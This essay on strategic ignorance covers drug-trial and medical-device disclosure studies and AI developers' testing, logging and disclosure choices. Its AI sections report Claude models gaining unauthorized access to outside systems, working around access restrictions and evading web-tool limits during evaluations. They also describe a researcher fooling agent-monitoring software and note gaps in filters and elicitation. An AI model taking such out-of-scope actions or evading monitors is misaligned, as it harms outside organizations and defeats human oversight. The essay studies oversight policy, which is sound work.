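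Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that companies suspended significantly more drug projects after the law and started fewer new ones. They compared projects that differed in how much information was public beforehand, which makes a general slump in drug development a less likely explanation. But they attribute the decline mainly to companies learning from their competitors' failures, which is the opposite of avoiding information. For example, a company may drop its own project after seeing a similar drug fail.

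The 2007 law was also a weak form of mandatory disclosure. Companies did not have to post results for drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never approved, so a company could often keep a failure private by abandoning the drug. The FDA could fine companies that broke the law but rarely did, according to a campaign group quoted by Dahm and colleagues. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues report in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that only 39.5 percent of trials reported results within a year.

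Cunningham and colleagues studied a stricter rule that took effect in January 2017 and extended the disclosure requirement to drugs that were never approved. They looked mainly at Phase 2 trials, which test a few hundred patients to see whether a drug works.

| Measure | Before the 2017 rule | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 results reported within two years | 68% | 78% |
| The same, successful trials only | 85% | 92% |
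| The same, unsuccessful or inconclusive trials only | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year | nearly 70% | under 50% |
| Active sites in a Phase 2 cancer trial after two years | about 8 | under 4 |

Companies disclosed more bad news, which was the purpose of the rule, but they also tested more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues argue that companies were waiting to see one another's results. An example based on their model shows why waiting can pay. Suppose a trial costs 20 and has a 30 percent chance of success, which would be worth 100. Running it now earns an average profit of 10. A competitor is about to test a similar drug, and there is a 50 percent chance that the two drugs will succeed or fail together. Otherwise their results are unrelated.

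If the competitor succeeds, the company's chance of success rises to 65 percent, and its trial is worth 45. If the competitor fails, the chance drops to 15 percent, and the trial is no longer worth running. The competitor has a 30 percent chance of success, so waiting for the result is worth 0.3 × 45, or 13.5. If the delay costs a tenth of that, the company still gets about 12, compared with 10 if it goes first. If it could not see the competitor's result, waiting would be worth only 9. In this example, the company waits if it has more than about a 32 percent chance of seeing the result.

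Disclosure reduces testing here because the company expects to get information free from someone else. Some of the lost trials would have been wasteful, but 15 percent of the drugs that the company drops after a competitor's failure would have worked. The example ignores competition for customers, which gives companies another reason to wait. If only one can profit, each would like to know whether the other has succeeded before spending money.

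The data show signs of this waiting. Companies were less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results, and this pattern appeared only from 2017 onward. They also responded to results for drugs that worked in the same way, becoming more likely to start a new trial as the number of successes rose and less likely as the number of failures rose.

Much of the slowdown in the table is measured only by comparing the years before and after the rule, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, so rising costs or changes in how companies run trials could explain part of it. Another analysis of the 2017 rule found that the number of new trials rose by 11.9 percent more for medical conditions in which few companies had been posting results than for those in which more had. A rule can slow individual trials and still lead to more of them, but together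 the two results make it hard to say that stricter disclosure reduced testing overall.

None of these studies looks separately at the trials that, in theory, a company would most like to avoid, which are trials of the side effects of a drug that is already selling well. A company has to run trials to get a new drug approved, whatever it must publish, but it has much more choice about these later ones. Only about 25 to 30 percent of drugs go through trials that monitor safety after approval. A fall in those trials, especially for drugs that companies had reason to worry about, would be stronger evidence of strategic ignorance than a fall in Phase 2 trials.

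### Six million reports on medical devices

The FDA requires makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that they learn about, and it normally puts these reports in a public database. From 1999 it let some companies instead send quarterly summaries, which it did not publish. The exemption started with 12 types of product, including breast implants and mechanical heart valves, and eventually covered 102. Few people outside the companies knew about it. Sales representatives could make a device seem safer than it was by leaving the unpublished reports out of their pitches.

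A news investigation revealed the program in March 2019. In June the FDA ended it and released 6 million reports. The public database held 9 million reports for the same period, covering more than 4,000 types of product.

Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation then fell by 17 percent in the affected markets, mainly because companies learned about problems with their competitors' devices. The fall was smaller in markets without close substitutes. The devices that companies introduced were safer and of higher quality, but more incremental.

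An earlier version of the paper, Cunningham and Kao (2025), put the fall at 19 percent. It measured innovation by counting applications to sell new devices from 2003 to 2023, and compared markets with at least one report in the hidden database to markets with none, before and after the release. The result held when Cunningham and Kao left out devices connected with Covid-19, and when they left out every company that made such devices.

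The way the program ended helps explain why applications fell. The FDA quietly began withdrawing the exemption in 2017, so some companies lost the ability to hide their own reports two years before anyone could read their competitors'. Applications in the affected markets fell by about 3 percent before the release, too little to distinguish from chance, and by about another 17 percent after it. They also fell in technologically similar markets where the FDA had released no reports, which suggests that companies were learning about a technology and not only protecting their own reputations.

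The results for individual companies are less clear. In an average year, a company had a 4.3 percent chance of applying to sell a new device in a market where it was already active. The table shows how that chance changed, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Whose reports were in the hidden database | After the FDA began withdrawing the exemption | Further change after the release |
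|---|---|---|
| The company's own | −3.5 (1.9) | −0.8 (1.7) |
| A competitor's | −0.9 (0.6) | −1.6 (0.6) |

Companies with reports of their own cut back when they could no longer hide new ones, and the estimated cut is large but imprecise. Competitors' reports account for more of the total decline, but the ability to hide bad news may have mattered a lot to the companies that had used it.

Lawsuits are another possible explanation. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that device companies introduce fewer new products in categories where people have sued over a device, and that public information about adverse events affects how likely lawsuits are. But it found no decline in patenting and no effect on other device categories. Cunningham and Kao found that patenting also fell and that the decline spread to related markets, so lawsuits probably don't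 explain the whole decline.

The study has the most convincing design of any in these industries, but its main measure is how many new devices companies tried to sell, which is evidence about innovation and only indirectly about testing. Nearly all the decline came from medium-risk devices, which companies can usually get cleared by showing that they resemble a device already on the market. It did not come from the high-risk devices that typically need clinical trials. The drop in applications does not necessarily mean, then, that companies ran fewer safety tests on each device.

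The released information came from problems that arose when doctors and patients used the devices, not from tests that companies had chosen to run. A manufacturer can't easily avoid hearing about a death that a hospital reports to it, though it can decide how hard to look for a pattern in such reports. To find out whether the loss of secrecy made manufacturers look less hard, a researcher would have to count their follow-up studies and complaint investigations before and after 2017.

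### How strong the causal evidence is

The evidence that a duty to disclose causes firms to avoid tests is weak. There is much better evidence that firms test little when the law does not require it, and that disclosure changes their behavior in other ways. The best studies have comparison groups but measure buyers' tests or new products. In the study that tracks companies' own trials most closely, the effect of the rule is hard to separate from other changes at the time. The beef industry's account of its motives is direct, but it comes from a handful of people and does not show how common the practice was.

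A drop in testing after a disclosure rule is also not enough to show strategic ignorance, because companies may instead be waiting to learn from competitors' results. In that case, a company with no competitors selling similar products should test as much as before. A company that fears its own results should test less even without such competitors, and should cut back most on the tests it expects to go badly.

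Laboratory experiments could separate these causes more clearly. In Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure game, every sender saw the secret number, so the game could not show whether a duty to reveal it would make some of them prefer not to look. An experimenter could charge senders a small fee to see the number and require a randomly chosen half to reveal whatever they see. If a sender's payoff rises linearly with the receiver's guess, the theory predicts that senders who must reveal the number will not pay to see it, but many who may stay silent will. Because of the random assignment, a difference in how often the two groups looked would be an effect of the rule. The experiment would not show how large the effect is in a company where engineers want the test, lawyers advise against it and the result could cost billions of dollars.

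## What AI developers can leave untested or unrecorded

Before it has any result to disclose, an AI developer decides which dangers to look for, when and how hard to look, and what to record. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that laws in California and New York and a European code of practice require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but let them write the framework themselves and judge their own compliance. Gallagher's organization, the Midas Project, tracks changes to these frameworks and apparent violations of them.

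### Which dangers and which models to test

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses three dangers: models acting against human intentions (misalignment), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that cyberattacks were not a fourth. Anthropic does test its models' hacking abilities, so the omission doesn't mean it skipped a test. Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons, which now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Anyone can find such a change by comparing two versions of a framework, but the comparison doesn't show why the developer made it.

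A developer can also decide that a rule does not cover a particular model. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. xAI already had the bad result when it released the model, so this was not strategic ignorance.

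A developer can also treat an updated model as already tested. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance." In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that those for Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had run additional ones and found the model safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model. In the meantime, outsiders could not tell whether Google had run new tests before the update.

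Some models are released without a safety report. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found no reported safety evaluation for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI rated the model behind its Deep Research tool a "medium" risk and promised to publish the evaluations later. Outsiders can download R1 and test it, but they could test Deep Research only in the form OpenAI offered to customers.

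### Before and after safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block harmful answers. A test before these safeguards are added measures what the model can do, and a test afterward measures whether the safeguards work. A developer that wanted reassuring numbers could run only the later test, in which a refusal counts as a good result. It would then not know how much harm the model could do if someone stole it or bypassed the safeguards.

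Bowen and colleagues compared what developers had reported and credited only OpenAI with testing a model, o1, both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests, but had not clearly defined those versions. Google had reported on Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Meta said it had not detected that Llama 3.1 gave malicious users any meaningful help, but it provided few details.

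They then tried to measure both things themselves. Because they had no access to the unprotected models, they estimated ability using chemistry questions harmless enough that the models would not refuse to answer. They then rewrote the same questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
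|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

A reader who saw only the first column could not tell o1 from GPT-4o, and one who saw only the second would find o1 much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 contained far more knowledge that a thief could exploit. These models are now old, and practice has improved in at least one area. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it is now standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

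### Models that only employees use

Developers have usually done most of their testing just before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this timing suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but not powerful AI. Before release, someone could steal a model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own during training or internal use. A developer that finds a problem can end internal use, but someone could still steal the model. METR wants developers to forecast dangerous abilities before training and at least test for them before many employees start using a model. A developer that waits until release can benefit from a model for months without knowing how dangerous it is.

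Some models never reach the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that developers use to do AI research, generate training data, test other models or maintain their own systems. A misaligned or compromised model in one of these roles could distort safety research or corrupt the training data for later models. California's law and the European code both touch on internal use, but neither specifies what developers should disclose about it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest reporting these models' scores on tests of research ability, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

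Anthropic has such a model, called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appears to be more powerful than the company's top Mythos model, but Anthropic does not plan to release it. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A reader who relied on system cards might never have heard of Model 2. It became public because Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports and chose to describe the model in one.

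### How hard to look

A developer that decides to run a test still controls how good it is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that many outside testers can only send a model questions and read its answers. With deeper access, they could examine its internal calculations or train it further to bring out hidden abilities. Testers get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

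Testers with limited access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. If they can use only the finished product, its safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and limits on use may leave too few runs for a reliable result. But developers have reasons to restrict access. Testers could leak trade secrets or misuse an unprotected model, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues add that a developer's reputation could suffer if worrying behavior became public, a concern closer to strategic ignorance than the others. They think developers could deal with most of the security and staffing problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements.

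### What to log, monitor and write down

Developers can also learn about dangers from records of what their models have done, if they keep and search them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz objected that the company had not noticed the incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

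The search also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incidents as serious as the first four. Anthropic had held evidence of the January incident for about seven months without knowing it, and could still discover the incident because it had kept the logs.

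Outside investigators depend on the same records. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research studied an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached major findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

Monitoring can have gaps that a reader would not suspect. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the company's own risk report. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the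 monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

What employees decide not to write down is even harder to check. The best-documented examples of lawyers discouraging employees from writing down findings, such as the advice described in Meta's internal messages, do not concern AI model evaluations.

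### What a reader can learn from a system card

A system card can be accurate without revealing most of these choices. The table assumes a card that reports results honestly but contains only what the developer chose to include.

| Developer's choice | What a reader can usually see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers to test for | The dangers with reported results | Whether the developer skipped other tests or withheld their results |
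| When to test | The release date, and sometimes test dates | How long employees used the model before the tests |
| How much elicitation to do | Methods and testing time, if described | How much better the model would have done with more effort |
| Whether to test before and after safeguards | Which version produced the reported scores | Scores for the other version |
| Whether to test internal models | Little or nothing | Possibly the model's existence |
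| What to log and monitor | A general description | Gaps in coverage, and transcripts nobody searched |
| What to write down | Nothing | Findings that staff discussed but never recorded |

Readers can become suspicious when a familiar test is missing, especially if the developer's last system card included it. They have much less reason to be suspicious when the developer ran the test badly or never announced the model.

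### Thresholds that make a finding expensive

Safety frameworks can discourage testing even if nobody outside the company sees the results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Gallagher explains that crossing certain thresholds would have required a slowdown that could devastate the company commercially while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

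Anthropic was in a similar position to the approved firm in the earlier threshold example. A developer that already believes its model is below the threshold has little to gain from a test, and the test may lead to expensive safeguards or a delay.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability with probability p, and a test detects the ability, if it exists, with probability d. The test raises no false alarms. If it detects the ability, the developer must spend C on safeguards. Without safeguards, a model with the ability would cost the developer L on average in lawsuits, lost customers and other damage, and the safeguards would prevent all of this. Before the cost of running it, the test is worth

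p × d × (L − C)

to the developer. The value is negative whenever the safeguards cost the developer more than they save it, even if they would save society far more. The table uses p = 0.3, C = 40 and L = 25.

| Test | Chance of detecting the ability | Value to the developer | Share of models that pass | Share of passing models with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | 40% | −1.80 | 88% | 20% |
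| Strong elicitation | 90% | −4.05 | 73% | 4% |

A developer that has promised to test, but not how hard, does better in this example with weak elicitation. A reader who learns only that the model passed cannot tell whether the chance of danger is 20 percent or 4 percent. If the developer would bear more of the harm, it does better with the strong test, which is worth 5.40 when L is 60, compared with 2.40 for the weak one. Competition makes testing less attractive by raising C, because a delay hurts the developer more when rivals can use it to get ahead.

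In this example, C comes from the developer's promise to act on what it finds. Disclosure makes that promise harder to break quietly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. This lowers C, so the company has less reason to avoid finding a dangerous ability, but finding one also guarantees less protection.

A missing test can even decide whether a threshold applies. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Such evaluations are hard to build,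 which may fully explain why OpenAI lacked one. But under OpenAI's reading of the rule, a better evaluation could have added to its obligations and could not have reduced them.

Developers also have some freedom in how they describe an uncertain result. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version of the report said it was plausible that the speedup did exceed 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had investigated the speedup and shared its doubts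 with METR, so the dispute is about what it told the public, not whether it avoided finding out.

### Is disclosure the motive?

Some employees describe pressure over what their companies publish. The online essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects several accounts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reported pushback on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk from AI. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its research on existential risk, but acknowledged that other employees might feel more pressure. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that their company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

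These accounts are mostly about publishing research, so they are better evidence of concealment than of strategic ignorance. A researcher who expects trouble publishing a finding may choose a different project, but the accounts do not show that anyone dropped a safety test for this reason. The essay states confidently that developers keep some safety research private, but its explanation is much more tentative. It suggests that lack of time and the effort of writing papers may explain most of it.

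The frameworks show a clearer response to legal duties. Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and left the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinizes AI companies, complained that the compliance document has no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic thus made fewer promises in the document that the law could enforce. A lawyer worried about liability would advise this, but it does not show that Anthropic ran fewer tests.

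Other factors explain many of the gaps at least as well. Cost and deadlines matter because complex evaluations need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out. Some abilities have no good test yet. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations look like a mistake the company was slow to notice, since it had nothing to gain from letting its models attack strangers.

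Developers also want to protect sensitive findings. A detailed report on a biological weapons test could help someone build one, and a report on research methods could help a competitor. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check the conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. But a company trying to stay ignorant would not have gathered this evidence and then shown it to an outside reviewer.

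Charnock, Moreno and colleagues acknowledge a motive closer to the theory of strategic ignorance: a developer that reveals how little humans supervise its internal models may attract attention from regulators, and publishing only a summary does not fully remove that risk. They argue that developers should still want to find such problems before they cause a serious incident. This argument is convincing for problems that would hurt the developer, but less so for those that would mainly hurt other people.

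### Bad news that developers published

Developers need tests to build models that customers will buy, and some of the same tests reveal dangers. A company that measures how well its model finds software flaws also learns something about how well the model could help a hacker. Anthropic also ran tests it could have avoided, on whether its models help people with dangerous biology. Amodei wrote that the company had very strong biological safeguards because the results were concerning, and that these safeguards were commercially costly.

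Anthropic has also disclosed unflattering incidents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Claude had also worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. It withheld the names of the organizations involved and some details of each case, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

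In August 2026, an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, was the first to report another set of incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October. A company gains little by staying quiet about what a government body has already published, so this analysis is weak evidence of openness. The search through 481 million transcripts is stronger evidence, because outsiders could not have known what was in them.

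Other developers have also accepted some outside scrutiny. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic also let METR review the misalignment section of its August risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, because they began before Anthropic gave METR staff wider access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards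 or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A company determined to hide bad news would probably have acted differently. The review's content is less reassuring. If a developer's methods might miss a higher risk, its low risk rating is like a pass on the weak test in the example, even if the company is trying hard and good methods do not yet exist.

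### Telling the explanations apart

Much of this evidence concerns Anthropic, partly because it has published a lot about itself. A company that avoided finding out about dangers would leave fewer incidents to study, so comparing companies by their published incidents could make the more careful one look worse.

The explanations predict different behavior. If cost is the reason, a developer should skip expensive tests whether or not its staff expect bad results, and should run more of them when computing gets cheaper. A developer short of time should run the tests it skipped soon after release. If testing methods are immature, a developer should pay for research to improve them and adopt a good test when someone else develops one. A developer that only wants to protect sensitive findings should still run the test and show the results to a regulator or auditor in confidence.

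A developer practicing strategic ignorance should skip even cheap, well-established tests when its staff expect bad results, and should not run them later. If it wants to avoid disclosure, it should be more willing to run the same test when it can keep the result private. If it wants to avoid crossing a threshold that triggers costly safeguards, privacy should matter less, and weakening the threshold should lead to more testing.

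Investigators would need internal company records to check most of these predictions. The most useful record would be a list of the tests employees proposed, with each test's estimated cost, the result they expected, and who rejected it if it was not approved. Rejecting one cheap test could be an oversight, but cost and deadlines would hardly explain why a company repeatedly rejected cheap tests that employees expected to go badly while approving expensive ones they expected to go well.

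## Rules that require testing as well as disclosure

A government can try to prevent strategic ignorance by requiring firms to test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this would be best if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. Whether a firm should run a test depends partly on the test's cost, which in their model differs from firm to firm and which the government cannot see.

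Real testing rules are often narrow. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but they don't have to test them for a heavier one or find out how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but they don't have to try a longer fire or check whether the smoke is toxic. A company that runs the required test has complied with the rule and may remain ignorant of the product's other risks.

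### When requiring a test is worth the cost

Polinsky and Shavell did not calculate the effect of a testing mandate in their two numerical examples, but readers can calculate it from their figures. In both examples, the harm is either 4 or 6, and a test costs 0.2 for half of firms and 1 for the other half.

| Rule | Welfare if the harm is usually 6 | Welfare if the harm is usually 4 |
|---|---|---|
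| Firms must disclose but need not test | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Firms need not disclose or test | 0.163 | 0.70 |
| Every firm must test and disclose | −0.225 | 0.38 |
| A regulator who knows each firm's costs decides who tests, and firms disclose | 0.163 | 0.80 |

Requiring every firm to test is the worst rule in both examples. A test costs 0.6 on average, but its information is worth only 0.225 to society in one example and 0.18 in the other. A fully informed regulator would require only the low-cost firms to test in the first example and would stop all firms from testing in the second.

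A general mandate does better when tests are cheap. If the test cost every firm 0.2, the mandate would raise welfare in the first example from 0.15 to 0.175. Firms that had to disclose the results would not run this test voluntarily, because it is worth only 0.175 to them.

These examples leave out what a firm might do to improve its product. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, considered a market in which buyers cannot see improvements. With values and costs multiplied by 64 to give whole numbers, a better production process raises the product's average value by 16 and costs an extra 1. A test costs 13 and gives a clear answer three times in four.

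Without a testing mandate, a firm that improves its product but doesn't test it spends 1 and gets nothing back. If it also tests, at a cost of 13, it spends 14 in total and can expect to gain only 12, which is three-quarters of 16. It therefore does neither. Under a mandate, it has to pay for the test anyway, so improving the product brings in 12 for an extra cost of 1. Every firm improves, and society gains 16 at a cost of 14. If the test cost 16 instead of 13, the same mandate would leave society worse off by 1.

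In Golding's model, the mandate helps only because it leads firms to make better products. When quality is fixed in the model, firms never test too little and sometimes test too much. For a safety test, the equivalent question is whether a firm required to take the test would build a safer product to pass it.

### What happens to a firm that does not test

The effect of a testing rule also depends on whether the law keeps an untested product off the market, treats it as dangerous or lets the firm sell it as usual. The earlier example of an AI developer choosing between weak and strong elicitation shows the difference. The model has a 30 percent chance of having a dangerous ability, safeguards cost 40, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards costs the developer 25 on average. Suppose also that releasing the model earns 100 before these costs.

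| If the developer does not test | Value to the developer of a weak test | Value of a strong test |
|---|---|---|
| It may release the model as usual | −1.80 | −4.05 |
| It must add the safeguards anyway | 30.70 | 28.45 |
| It may not release the model | 90.70 | 88.45 |

The second and third rules both make the developer want to test. But under all three rules, the weak test is worth 2.25 more to the developer than the strong one, because it is less likely to find something that requires safeguards. A penalty for not testing therefore doesn't lead the developer to choose the strong test, so someone else has to decide how good the test must be.

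Drug approval rules ban the sale of untested drugs and have a regulator judge the tests. In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Since 1962 they have also had to show that the drug works and wait for the FDA to approve it.

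A drug company designs its own trials, but the FDA reviews the plans and can reject weak evidence, so a trial designed to be easy to pass may waste money. The agency has less influence over safety studies of drugs already on sale, though since 2007 it has been able to order some of them.

The European Union's REACH regulation, which came into force in 2007, sets a similar rule for industrial chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data before selling it. This principle is known as "no data, no market." REACH requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, so the most expensive tests apply to the chemicals that bring in the most money.

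REACH has produced data of uneven quality on more than 20,000 chemicals. The threat of losing the market ensures that companies file something, but does less to ensure that the data are good. The European Chemicals Agency checks that each registration is complete when it arrives, but later examines the quality of only some. In 2018 it found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the registrations it examined closely. The share among all registrations was probably lower, because the agency had mostly chosen ones it suspected of having problems. Companies can often replace a test with a prediction based on a similar chemical, and the agency has found many of these predictions poorly justified. By the time it asks for a proper study, the company may have been selling the chemical for years.

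Treating an untested product as dangerous is milder than banning it. Anthropic did this voluntarily in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company said it could no longer rule out the need for these protections, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that they were needed. A developer that follows such a policy cannot avoid paying for safeguards by skipping a test, because it must apply the same safeguards whether the result is bad or unknown.

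But Anthropic wrote the policy itself, and it weakened the policy in February 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause. The company still uses strong biological safeguards, but uncertainty about a model now has milder consequences for it than in 2025. No AI law in force requires a developer to treat a model as dangerous if the developer has not run a particular test on it.

### The European duty to test

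Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to test general-purpose models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company can dispute the presumption, but it cannot avoid the duty to test by not looking for dangerous abilities. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing (red-teaming), and assess and reduce the risks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

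The Act does not say which tests to run. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives some of the missing detail. Its safety chapter commits developers who sign it to assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers choose their own evaluations, but these must be at least state of the art and must elicit as much from the model as a realistic attacker could. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer shows that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

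Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission's AI Office how it does so.

Requiring state-of-the-art tests avoids one weakness of the bicycle rule, because the standard rises as methods improve. It also addresses the developer's preference for a weak test. But judging whether a test meets the standard takes expertise. In *The Courtesy Regime*, harmoniousdiscourse puts the number of staff enforcing the rules against the world's leading developers at about 38. The AI Office can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

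Under the code, the AI Office receives a detailed report on each model, normally by the time of release. The public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Customers may therefore not learn of a bad result that a firm reports to the regulator, which lowers the commercial cost of finding it.

The European rules are weakest for models that stay inside the company. The Act applies to models placed on the European market. Signatories to the code must start assessing those models during development, but a model that a company uses only for its own research generally falls outside the rules.

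### State laws in America

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of outside testers, and risks from internal use.

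This makes a test compulsory once a company has promised it, but lets the company decide what to promise. If its framework commits it to a specific biology test for every model, it must run that test. Its duty is much vaguer if the framework says it will consider biological risks using appropriate methods, although both versions describe an approach. When a company releases a model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework, the results, and how far outsiders were involved.

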